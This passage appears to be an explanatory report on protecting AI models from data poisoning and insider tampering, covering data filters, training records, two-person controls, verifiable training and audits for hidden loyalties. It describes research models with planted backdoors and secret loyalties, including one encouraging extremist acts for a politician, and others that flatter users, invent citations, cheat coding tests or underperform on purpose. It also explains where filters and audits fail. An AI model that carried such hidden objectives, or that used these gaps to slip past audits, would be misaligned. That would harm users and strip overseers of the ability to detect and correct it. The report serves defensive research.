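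Banerjee and Aarne note that their calculation leaves out false alarms. If the filter catches 99 percent of the 25,000 poisoned documents but also flags 0.01 percent of the clean ones, it will flag 24,750 poisoned documents and about 1 million clean ones. Only about 2.4 percent of the flagged documents would then be poisoned. This hardly matters for the filter's main purpose, since the developer can discard everything flagged and lose only 0.01 percent of its data. But the false alarms make it hard to tell whether an attack took place. Reading the flagged documents at one minute each would take about 17,000 hours.

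### Text that looks harmless

Filtering also relies on poisoned text being recognizable. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) reported that some traits can pass from one model to another through training data that looks harmless, and *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) found the same under more realistic conditions.

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defenses that work on the data, some of which were given a full description of the attack and its target. The main filters caught every sample of a conventional backdoor but no more than about 6 percent of the new poison. The same kinds of filter flagged 3.6 to 7.8 percent of clean samples, so they detected the new poison little or no better than chance. At those rates, they would also wrongly remove 360 to 780 million documents out of 10 billion.

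Banerjee and Aarne wanted a record of which model generated the text mainly because Cloud and colleagues had seen traits pass between models with the same base model. This gave developers a reason to be wary of training a model on text from its close relatives. But Draganov and colleagues found that traits also pass between unrelated model families, so a record showing that text came from an unrelated model doesn't guarantee that the text is safe.

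There are two reasons not to overstate the danger. First, most of the datasets in *Phantom Transfer* consisted entirely of poisoned samples, and success depended on the share of samples that were poisoned, not their number, unlike in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 samples had about the same effect as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. Clean data may therefore dilute this kind of poison, and an inserter would need control over much of a fine-tuning dataset, which an employee or supplier is more likely to have than an outsider. Second, the trait was only a fondness for a country, a religion or a public figure. Whether the same mechanism could produce a model that plans in service of a loyalty and conceals it is, in Kwon's view, one of the most important open questions.

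Records can still help investigators when nobody can recognize poisoned data by reading it. If an audit finds that a model favors some company, investigators can look up which suppliers and data-generating models contributed to its training. They could also test the data's effect directly by fine-tuning a test model on each source's data separately and seeing which source produces the same favoritism.

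Records also make filters more useful after poisoned data has got past the first one. Suppose 250 poisoned documents remain among 10 billion. A new detector that catches 99 percent of them, with false alarms on 0.01 percent of clean documents, would flag about 250 poisoned documents and a million clean ones, so about one flagged document in 4,000 would be poisoned. If records narrow the search to 10 million documents from suspect sources, the same detector raises only about 1,000 false alarms, and about one flagged document in five is poisoned. This works only if the poison came from those sources and the new detector doesn't miss the same documents as the first filter. Banerjee and Aarne list the related problem of finding the training samples responsible for a behavior that defenders have already identified as open but more manageable than general filtering.

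### Who gains from better records and better filters

In the earlier harm calculation, filtering mainly lowers the chance that an outsider's attempt succeeds. Records make it harder for insiders to add data secretly. They also raise the chance of later catching whoever inserted a backdoor or hidden objective, if someone notices a problem before it does serious harm.

An outside attacker gains almost nothing from reading how a record-keeping system works, because planted text enters through normal data collection anyway. An employee might learn which channels the developer doesn't log, so details about gaps in coverage are more sensitive than the system's design. Research on better records therefore clearly favors defenders and is fairly safe to share.

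Filters lose more of their effectiveness when inserters learn about them. An outsider with a copy of the filter could test one version of a text after another in an afternoon, instead of planting text, waiting for a developer to collect it and release a model, and then guessing why the attempt failed. This is the main reason to keep the details confidential. Banerjee and Aarne would also divide the work among separate teams so that no employee understands the whole system. But secrecy protects only the tools a developer has built for itself. Graf and colleagues assume that attackers can already run the filtering tools that others have released.

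Secrecy also causes problems inside the company. Banerjee and Aarne concede that separating teams slows them down, may produce worse filters and gives more power to the few people who know how everything fits together. One of those people could weaken the filter instead of evading it. To guard against this, Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting samples known to be malicious and checking that the filter catches them. This test would reveal a filter that someone had replaced with a much worse one, but it could miss one that had been altered to let through one particular kind of text.

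A developer that keeps its training data can recheck everything its earlier models learned from whenever it gets a new filter, so for years it can test outsiders' poisoned data with filters they couldn't have prepared for. If it deletes the data, new filters can protect only future models. Employees who work on fine-tuning have an advantage over outsiders, because they can test poisoned data against the current filter and add it shortly before training. Logging every use of the filter would help detect this testing, since submitting dozens of versions of one text would look odd.

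Neither measure restrains executives who control both the data and the log. But they could be required to deposit a hash of the complete dataset with an outside body before releasing a model. The hash would reveal practically nothing about the data, but an auditor who later received the dataset could confirm that nobody had changed it since. *Atlas* likewise gives outside verifiers access to its log. An executive could still train the model on additional data that never entered the record, which is why the link between the data and the training run matters.

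In his paper for Forethought, Davidson says companies may need to start building systems for recording training data well before the danger arrives, because nobody can create the records after the fact. Research might show that defenders can win only if a company records all its training data. He thinks companies will more likely than not have such records by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic, because capable AI systems would speed up the engineering. But he thinks companies are most likely to lack them if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, because there would be little time to build the systems.

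## Can shared control of training runs keep one person from tampering?

A complete record of training data offers little protection if one employee can train the model on something else or replace the finished weights. Developers can guard against this with multi-party control, a rule that no single person can change or release a model, its data or its training code. Software or hardware has to enforce the rule, because a written policy doesn't stop someone whose access lets them skip the approvals. Multi-party control works well against a lone employee, but less well if the person tampering can give the approvers orders or if honest approvers don't notice what is wrong with a change.

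### One change, from proposal to release

Suppose Ostrel, the invented supplier from the hospital example, has bribed an engineer at the company that makes the hospital's model. The engineer wants to add fine-tuning data that favors Ostrel. The controls below combine ordinary software practice with measures that Banerjee and Aarne recommend.

The engineer submits the data and any accompanying code with a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The signature covers the exact files, so it no longer matches if someone edits them later. This stops people from submitting changes in a colleague's name or swapping files after review.

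Two other people must then approve and sign the files before the storage system accepts them, so the engineer can't add the data alone. If the approvers notice how many samples praise one supplier, the attempt fails at this step.

An automated system starts the training run and uses only approved files. It logs the code, the data, the settings and every interruption. This blocks an engineer from feeding in extra data while the model trains, unless they can also break into the system.

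During the run, the system saves checkpoints (copies of the weights at intervals) and signs each one. Fine-tuning usually starts from a model that another team produced, and the signatures stop the engineer from substituting a different model.

Testers then examine the finished model, the system calculates a hash of the weights they tested, and at least two people sign that hash to authorize release. This prevents someone from having one model tested and releasing another. Banerjee and Aarne want the log to include who approved the release, what testing took place and how the model should behave.

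After release, the servers that answer the hospital's questions periodically hash the weights they are running and compare the result with the authorized hash to detect whether someone has swapped the weights. Banerjee and Aarne note that someone could also swap the system prompt for one that contains a backdoor's trigger, so the servers should hash and check the prompt too.

A customer may not want to take the developer's word that this comparison happens. Newer chips can provide attestation, a signed report of what software a machine is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a remote party can check these reports for the main processor and the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the calculation. If the attested software hashes the weights as it loads them, the customer learns which model is answering.

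Attestation and encryption add little delay. In *EnclaveX* (2026), a full attestation took about 1.2 seconds, roughly 1 percent longer than the standard procedure. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that encrypting traffic between the processors slows a model with 8 billion parameters by under 7 percent and one with 70 billion by close to zero. But it also reports that chip makers have accepted weaker resistance to physical attacks in return for speed. That is a serious weakness if the person suspected of tampering runs the data center.

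All these checks would still pass if both approvers accepted the Ostrel data in good faith. They can show that the released model came from the files the approvers saw, but not that the approvers understood those files.

### Why a model is harder to check during training

Finished weights don't change, so one hash is enough to identify them. Training changes the weights at every step, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that this leaves no stable hash to compare against. To check whether anyone tampered with a particular step, an auditor has to repeat it and see if the same weights come out.

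Repeating a training run on different hardware ordinarily doesn't give exactly the same result, because computers round the results of their calculations and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different hardware combines the parts in different orders. The differences are tiny at first, but they carry over into every later step.

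Because of rounding differences, two training runs that no one tampered with can end with slightly different weights and completely different hashes. An auditor can accept weights that are close enough, but slight tampering may then fall within the margin allowed for rounding.

Repeating a whole run would also cost as much as the original, and the developer would have to reveal its data and weights to whoever repeated it. Even a successful repetition might not prove that the developer's account of the training is true. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) raises the possibility that a developer could construct a second, false history that leads to the same weights.

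### Checking part of a run

Shavit's proposal was meant to help governments check that developers follow rules on large training runs. Chips would save the weights in their memory at random moments, so that a developer couldn't load innocent weights just beforehand, and store a hash that the developer couldn't alter. The developer would also keep a transcript of the run, containing its data, settings and checkpoints, and commit to parts of it before training by depositing a hash. An inspector could later ask for the transcript behind any saved weights and repeat selected segments of the training. To protect trade secrets, the inspector would do this on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

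The design doesn't cover small-scale training, including much fine-tuning. That is a large gap in protection against hidden behavior, since an employee who wants to insert a backdoor would probably use fine-tuning data.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed the transcript into a set of tests called "proof-of-training-data". A model temporarily does better on text it has just learned from than on comparable new text, so one test checks whether a checkpoint shows this effect on the data the developer says it used. If the effect is missing, the developer has probably misreported something. Another test derives the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset, so changing one document would change the entire order. The new tests need as little as 1.3 percent of the original run's computing power, although an auditor must also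 repeat some segments of the run to get strong guarantees.

These tests are much better at finding missing data than undeclared data, because an auditor can't test a model's memory of documents that nobody has disclosed. Repeating a segment can reveal additions. In the experiments, it revealed undeclared text equal to 5 percent of a segment of about 490 million tokens, or around 25 million tokens. That is nearly 60 times the roughly 420,000 tokens in the 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiments. Choi and colleagues said that their method could not yet spot inserted backdoors. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because the data doesn't exist in advance.

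A later paper, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), tries to remove the rounding differences by having the trainer record rounding decisions so that an auditor with different hardware can round the same way. This takes extra time and storage, requires an auditor whom everyone trusts with the weights, and, as of that paper, did not work for training spread across many machines.

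In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model using arithmetic that gives identical results on several makes of processor. They published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. An outsider can repeat any step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches exactly, and many outsiders could divide the run among themselves.

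By Gensyn's own measurements, this took about five times as much compute time as optimized training. That comparison left out hashing, which the released run did at every step. With hashing included, the company's throughput figures imply about 6.7 times as much. Partly because of the extra compute time, the team used far less training text than was used for a comparable open model, and Open-1B scored worse on standard tests.

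Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduced the overhead by checking only a sample of updates. Their system records a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights in a signed log at every update, and repeats about 1 percent of updates to check them. For a 2-billion-parameter model, training took at most 19 percent longer and used at most 11 percent more memory. They report that the system is almost certain to detect undeclared data in the amounts that earlier poisoning studies had found effective.

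In those tests, the undeclared data was spread evenly through the run, which makes it easier for a sample to catch. If each update has a chance *p* of being repeated and *k* updates are dishonest, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* at 1 percent, the chance of detection is 92 percent for 250 dishonest updates but about 10 percent for ten. Sampling therefore catches sustained tampering much more reliably than brief tampering. A developer can compensate by checking a larger share of the most sensitive stages. Fine-tuning is a natural candidate because it is short.

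*ReplayAudit* (2026) tested this kind of check on fine-tuning by an outside contractor, with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. All 2,100 repeated steps matched the sealed records exactly. The test also included poisoned data that the contractor had properly recorded. This was a negative control, a case the method isn't supposed to catch, because repeating a step, like checking a hash, can't show whether the recorded data was clean.

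| Method | What the researchers tested | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Pretraining, 124 million parameters | New tests take 1.3% of training compute |
| Liu and Sharma | Pretraining, up to 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| *ReplayAudit* | Fine-tuning, 7 to 14 billion parameters | Steps 9 to 13% slower |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Pretraining, 1.6 billion parameters | About 5 times the cost, without hashing |

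These overheads aren't directly comparable. Open-1B's includes the work of getting identical results on different hardware, and Open-1B ran on 48 GPUs, while Liu and Sharma measured their overhead on two. The tested models are also much smaller than the largest models. Banerjee and Aarne's example of a large model has 5 trillion parameters, more than 350 times as many as the largest model in the table.

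Reinforcement learning may be less of an obstacle to reproducible training than it was in 2023. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that engineers have made reinforcement learning fully reproducible by building on methods that make a model's answers exactly repeatable. The first version of those methods cut the number of answers a system could produce in a given time by about 61 percent, and a later version cut it by about 34 percent. The paper calls exact repeatability a "tractable engineering problem".

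Another approach is to run the training inside protected hardware and rely on the hardware's attestation instead of repeating the training to check it. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says this is often impractical for large models on the most widely available hardware, and instead uses a small protected core to recheck a sample of the work done by ordinary GPUs. *Atlas* left attested training across many machines to future work.

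### Two approvers and one superior

Invented numbers show why it matters who the approvers are. Suppose each of two approvers has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, independently of the other. Both are compromised in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, of cases. Now add a 3 percent chance that one superior can pressure both of them into approving. The rule then fails in

1 − (1 − 0.0025) × (1 − 0.03) ≈ 3.2 percent

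of cases, about 13 times as often. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the superior, so adding a third approver who answers to the same person hardly helps.

| Invented arrangement | Chance that the rule fails |
|---|---|
| One approver, no pressure from above | 5% |
| Two independent approvers | 0.25% |
| Two approvers under one superior | 3.2% |
| Three approvers under one superior | 3.0% |
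| Two under one superior, and one beyond that person's reach | 0.16% |

An inserter who can choose the approvers is more likely to succeed. If ten employees are eligible and each has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, there is an 8.6 percent chance that at least two are. An inserter who knows which two can send every change to them. Assigning two approvers at random brings the chance that both are compromised back to 0.25 percent for any one change.

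Honest mistakes could matter more than bribery or pressure. If an honest approver misses a well-disguised change 30 percent of the time, each approver fails in 33.5 percent of cases once the chance of compromise is included. Both fail in about 11 percent, even without a superior applying pressure. Halving the chance of compromise would lower that only to about 10 percent, while cutting the miss rate from 30 to 10 percent would lower it to about 2 percent. If these numbers are at all realistic, tools that show approvers what a dataset would do to a model would help more than stricter background checks.

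When an AI system reviews a change to a training run, a second approval adds little unless it comes from a person or an unrelated system. Two copies of one model will tend to miss the same things, and if someone has already given that model a secret loyalty, both copies may approve changes that pass that loyalty on to the next model.

### When the inserter runs the company

An engineer can't waive the two-person rule, but a chief executive might be able to. If the administrator who issues signing keys reports to the executive, the executive can have keys issued to more compliant or fictitious approvers. A developer could prevent this by requiring a key from someone the executive can't dismiss, such as an outside auditor, before anyone can add approvers or change the rule.

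Emergency exceptions are another way around the controls. A company needs a way to make urgent repairs when an approver is asleep or a release is failing, but an executive who can declare an emergency can use it to install a different model. An exception is less dangerous if it expires after a few hours, leaves a log entry that nobody can delete, and automatically notifies someone outside the company. The company can then review the change under the normal rule.

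Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as precedents for what can happen when power is concentrated without accountability. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, since it sold cars that behaved differently during official tests. Banerjee and Aarne also warn against focusing only on executives, because junior researchers have direct access to data and weights and their actions attract less attention.

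Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends security that holds even against senior executives. It says a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but gives government oversight and technically enforced terms of service as examples of safeguards that no leader could remove alone. Other safeguards are harder to remove if they work efficiently and staff are convinced of their value. The report also suggests that some leaders would consider seizing power only if a clear opportunity arose, so controls that a leader could eventually dismantle might still help by preventing that opportunity.

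An outside party could verify a good deal without running the company's systems. It could keep a copy of the log's latest hash, which would reveal any later rewriting. It could choose training steps at random and have them repeated on a neutral cluster, and it could use attestation to check that customers are using the authorized weights. These checks wouldn't show whether the approvers acted freely.

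Shared control also couldn't rule out a secret training run on other machines. Such a run matters less if every model in use has to match an authorized hash, because the secretly trained model would fail that check. But the check has to include models the company uses only internally, since those could pass a secret loyalty on to their successors.

Attestation is also weaker against the hardware's owner. Shavit notes that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its security features. He proposes that inspectors examine a random sample of chips, since most such attacks leave visible damage.

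### Promises and verified practice

A developer's claim that it requires two approvals, runs an insider-threat program or keeps development logs is evidence only once someone independent has examined the records or tried to defeat the controls. The wording of the claim also matters, because many AI security measures are meant to stop people from stealing weights. A rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights doesn't restrict who can alter them. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the research organization RAND has published a framework for preventing theft, but that nobody had produced an equivalent for tampering when they wrote.

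They call the industry's infrastructure security in 2026 "significantly underdeveloped" and write that the friction security causes keeps companies from adopting many measures. This is a general judgment about the industry, not an audit of any particular developer. They recommend stronger insider-threat programs, voluntary standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and exercises in which teams from the intelligence agencies attack developers' infrastructure. Forethought wants governments to require its safeguards through procurement terms, regulation and legislation. These proposals aren't evidence that any company already takes such measures.

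Open-1B comes closer to verified practice, since anyone can test Gensyn's claims about the run. But the assurance this offers depends on how many of the run's steps, roughly 85,000 at its main batch size, independent people have actually repeated. Gensyn also owns the arithmetic library that makes exact repetition possible, so auditors depend partly on the company's own software. A developer with valuable trade secrets would be unlikely to publish as much and would need something like Shavit's neutral cluster instead.

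When a large developer announces such controls, four details would show how well they protect against tampering: whether they cover changes to the weights as well as copying, whether they bind executives, how many exceptions the company granted in the past year, and who outside the company has confirmed this information.

### What the controls cost

Banerjee and Aarne expect many of these measures to slow developers down, and want research into versions that cause less friction. Part of the delay is waiting for approvers. If a company makes 40 changes a day and two people each spend half an hour reviewing every change, the reviews take 40 hours of skilled work a day. Reviewers under that much pressure may start approving changes without reading them.

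A developer can limit this by applying the strict rule only to models that might be released or given important work inside the company. Researchers could experiment freely as long as nobody could release the resulting weights or use them for important work. If an experiment succeeded, the company would repeat it under the strict rule, with approved code and data. This uses some extra computing power but spares approvers from reviewing hundreds of failed ideas.

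Storage is a problem mainly for developers that can't repeat their training exactly. One copy of the weights in Banerjee and Aarne's example takes 10 terabytes, so saving the weights at every step of a million-step run (an invented figure) would take 10 million terabytes. Storing a 32-byte hash for each step would take only 32 megabytes in total, but a hash is useful only if an auditor can reproduce the step exactly. Repeatable arithmetic is slower, but with it a developer could keep every thousandth checkpoint, about 10,000 terabytes, and recalculate anything in between.

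Shared control, like data filters, can concentrate knowledge in a few people. Those who understand the training system well enough to review changes to it become obvious targets for bribery or pressure. Training more reviewers and rotating them reduces this danger but also gives more people detailed knowledge of the system.

### What an inserter learns from published designs

The two-person rule and random checking still work when an inserter knows about them. An inserter who knows that auditors repeat 1 percent of updates can't tell which ones, provided that the auditors choose at random after the developer has committed to the record.

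Liu and Sharma tested their fingerprint by attacking it with full knowledge of its design. In tests on a model with 100 million parameters, the check caught every altered model they reported. They claim security only against simple attacks like these, and an attacker with more resources might mount stronger ones. The fast version of their check also relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's machine, and they assume the trainer can't forge or modify it. Publishing the work lets other researchers test that assumption before anyone depends on it.

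Shavit sees some value in letting inspectors keep some of their tests private, as nuclear inspectors do, since a developer has to commit to its transcript before it knows which tests they will run. The rest of the design can still be public, and outsiders need it to verify anything themselves.

Details of a particular company's system are more sensitive than its general design. A list of the people who can grant exceptions, the machines that aren't yet logged or the chips with unrepaired flaws would show someone planning to tamper with a training run where to start. Developers can publish the general design and share these details only with auditors.

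## What can audits of a finished model find?

If approvers let poisoned data through in good faith, shared control won't reveal it, and an auditor has to find its effect in the model itself. In a black-box audit, the auditor uses only the model's inputs and outputs, as a customer would. In a white-box audit, the auditor also examines the weights or the activations, the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text.

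Auditors have had some success finding backdoors with a fixed trigger phrase and planted habits that show up in ordinary conversation. They have had much less success finding narrow secret loyalties, even when they knew whom the model favored.

### Questioning a model about its loyalties

Lamerton and Roger gave three versions of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 a secret loyalty to the same politician, whom the paper doesn't name. The versions had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. If a user showed signs of extremism and wanted to take drastic action that would help the politician, the models encouraged the action. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

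The loyalty activated in about 70 percent of the 200 test conversations where it should have, at every size. It wrongly activated in at most 2.5 percent of conversations where users supported the politician without extreme intentions, and in at most 1 percent where users with extreme intentions favored a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models at five levels of knowledge, trying the same five techniques at each level. They asked the model directly, wrote the opening words of its answer for it, wrote the opening words of what looked like its private notes, had it continue a plain text outside the chat format, and let it write both sides of a conversation.

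| Level | What the auditor knows | Best detection rate in the three models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | When this loyalty activates, but not whom it serves | 0% |
| 4 | Whom it serves, but not when it activates | 17% |
| 5 | Both | Not counted, since the auditor already knows the answer |

Each rate comes from only 30 answers per model, technique and level. Zero out of 30 is weak evidence on its own, because a technique that worked 9 percent of the time would still produce zero out of 30 in about 6 percent of such tests. But at the three lowest levels, all 1,350 answers, across 45 combinations of model, technique and level, revealed nothing. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, even though the answers aren't fully independent, since each prompt ran three times.

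The 17 percent at level 4 comes from the middle-sized model, which revealed the loyalty in five of 30 answers to direct questions. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 34 percent. The other two models revealed it in three of 30 answers to direct questions. In three more models, trained on a smaller share of poisoned data, no technique succeeded more than once in 30 attempts.

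These are rates per answer, so a persistent auditor might do better than they suggest. At 10 percent per answer, the chance of at least one revealing answer in 30 is

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96 percent.

Recognizing the real objective is harder, because models asked leading questions often make up hidden objectives that nobody gave them. Lamerton and Roger screened the answers with an AI judge that had an exact description of the loyalty, which a real auditor wouldn't have. Even so, when they read the 106 answers it flagged, they rejected 35.

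They also used Petri, a tool in which an AI agent holds whole conversations with a model and a second AI system scores them. Through level 4, the loyal models scored about the same as unmodified ones. At level 5, where the agent knew everything, the loyal behavior appeared in 40 to 50 percent of the 20 conversations with each of the three models. But the unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of its conversations. A small model may go along with an extreme request regardless of who benefits.

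An auditor therefore needs to compare principals as well as models. Lamerton and Roger tested the 7-billion-parameter model at level 5 with the real principal and with four other politicians as substitutes. The five fixed techniques drew out loyal answers 18 percent of the time for the real principal and 4 to 8 percent of the time for the substitutes. At level 4, Petri's scores did not differ meaningfully between the real principal and the substitutes.

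The loyalty was so narrow that even Petri's fully informed agent activated it less often than the test conversations did. This narrowness helped it escape the audits, but it would also make the model less dependable for whoever it was loyal to. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker could create a loyalty that activates more reliably.

### Checking the training data instead

The same loyalty was easier to find in the data that produced it. Lamerton and Roger took three datasets with different shares of poisoned data. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, rate 100 random conversations from each dataset from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were as training data, without telling it about the loyalty.

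| Share of dataset poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Poisoned conversations expected in a sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 12 or 13 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The samples are very small. Five out of seven is compatible with a true share between 36 and 92 percent, and one out of three provides very little evidence. The last column, calculated from the poisoned share, also suggests that the top rating missed at least half of the poisoned examples. A developer can tolerate that because one example that really is poisoned is enough to start an investigation.

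But the test favored the monitor. The poisoned conversations openly encouraged extreme acts, unlike the harmless-looking text in Draganov and colleagues' experiments, which filters could hardly tell from clean data. They also made up a far larger share of the data than an outsider could hope to poison in pretraining, where a random sample of 100 documents would almost certainly contain no poison. This kind of monitoring suits fine-tuning, where datasets are small enough to read in full and an inserter needs to poison a larger share. A hospital that buys the finished model can't use this method because it never sees the training data.

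### Searching through a list of principals

Knowing whom the loyalty served helped the auditors a little, but knowing when it activated did not. This is some reason to start an audit with the short list of plausible principals. The hospital could add its suppliers, including Ostrel, to that list. Nobody can write a comparable list of situations that might activate a loyalty.

An auditor could next test every principal in every situation, but Lamerton and Roger point out that the amount of testing grows quickly. With 50 principals and 40 situations (both numbers invented), there are 2,000 combinations. At 20 conversations per combination, the number they suggest as an example, the auditor would need 40,000 conversations, plus the same tests on unmodified models for comparison.

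Twenty conversations would also be too few. Suppose loyal answers appear at a rate *p*₁ for the real principal and *p*₂ for the substitutes. The number of answers an auditor needs for each is approximately

*n* ≈ (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *z*₁ depends on how many false alarms the auditor will tolerate and *z*₂ on how many real loyalties the auditor is willing to miss. Take 18 percent for the real principal and 6 percent for the substitutes, close to the rates in the experiment. To catch 80 percent of real differences with a 5 percent false-alarm rate (*z*₁ = 1.645, *z*₂ = 0.842), the auditor needs about 90 answers for each.

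A false-alarm rate of 5 percent is acceptable for one suspicion, but over 2,000 combinations it produces about 100 false leads. To keep the chance of at least one false lead in the whole search near 5 percent, *z*₁ must rise to about 4.06. The auditor then needs about 340 answers per combination, or 680,000 in all, before any comparisons. The rates in this example also come from an auditor who knew the activation condition. In most of the 2,000 combinations, the situation would not meet that condition, and a loyal model would behave normally.

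Lamerton and Roger suggest ranking the candidates by how threatening they are and grouping similar situations together. A two-stage search would save more. The auditor could first ask broad questions about all 50 principals, at 90 answers each, and then test only the five most suspicious in all 40 situations. The two stages take 4,500 and 68,000 answers, together about a tenth of the full search. This works only if naming the principal is enough to reveal the loyalty slightly, as it was in a few direct questions at level 4. If the loyalty had no effect outside its situation, the auditor would drop the right principal in the first stage.

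### What auditing games have found

Researchers can test auditors with a game in which a red team trains a model to have a hidden objective and a blue team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with four blue teams and a model that exploited flaws in how its answers were scored. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

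Lamerton and Roger add that auditors could recover the objective with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into separate features, some of which correspond to recognizable ideas. Direct questioning never revealed the objective under realistic conditions. In another game, run by Taylor and colleagues in 2025, auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

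Such games need skilled people, who can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the blue team with an AI agent, which they could run as often as they liked. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, by planting each of 14 behaviors in four ways. The behaviors include subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, and giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but positive feedback. All the models had some training against admitting the planted behavior.

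The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated one model at a time and then submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if at least one was right. The agent ran 16 times on each combination of model and tool.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus plain-text continuations of prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus user messages written by the audited model, with a helper model | 53.2% |
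| Chat, plus control over how the model's answers begin, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus records of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus answers from a version with activations pushed toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were black-box and depended on the helper model, which wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results at once. When the agent had to operate the same techniques itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had the option of making the model continue plain text, it never used that option.

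White-box tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on some of the easier models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confession. Average success across all tools ranged from 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models to 22.2 percent for the hardest, so the way a behavior was installed mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. Nobody knows which group a real inserter's model would resemble.

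Good evidence didn't always lead the agent to a good guess. One planted behavior was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder turned up features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The "honest" versions often reported faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

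Of the detailed cases, the favoritism toward Anthropic's researchers was the most like a secret loyalty. The agent rarely noticed it through ordinary chat, and no white-box tool helped. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different laboratories, and found the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. This is an easy way to get a shortlist of possible principals, at least when the training data named the principal.

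Different tools also missed different things. The agent identified a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs with the Petri records and 17 of 64 with ordinary chat. For a model that withheld information to protect animals, it succeeded in 37 runs with the Petri records and 60 with chat. An auditor would do better to run both tools separately than to pick the one with the higher average.

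These rates don't measure the chance that a real audit would catch an inserter. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behavior and the agent knew it, so the results don't measure how often it would accuse a clean model. With ten guesses, even a successful run contained several wrong accusations. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrowly trained models like theirs may be easier to audit than models whose unwanted behavior arose more diffusely. On the other hand, the agent ran on a small model from 2025, and they think more capable agents may make better use of the same tools.

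### Reading a model's activations

White-box methods looked more promising in 2024, when MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested simple probes on "sleeper agents", backdoored models the company had built for research. A probe is a small formula that computes a score from a model's activations. The researchers calibrated theirs on generic pairs of statements that didn't mention the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes distinguished imminent misbehavior from normal operation with an AUROC above 99 percent, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99 percent of the time.

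A probe like this can detect a backdoor when it activates, but it doesn't tell an auditor which trigger to try. It can't detect the backdoor before release if no one has entered the trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use. The result also comes from a few models with artificial backdoors. According to the same review, it may not carry over to other model families or to a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

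Later work has also recognized known triggers without showing that it can find unknown ones. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers. The features that detected a trigger also did not necessarily control the switch in language.

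Qin, Hua and colleagues instead started with a bad action that an auditor already fears and tried to find what would trigger it. Someone who suspects that a model is loyal to a particular company is in roughly this position. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They could find the trigger in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

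### Searching for a trigger

If a backdoor's trigger is a fixed phrase, an auditor can in principle find it by trying phrases. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It assumed that the auditor has the weights and knows which behavior to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model and does not know whether the model has a backdoor.

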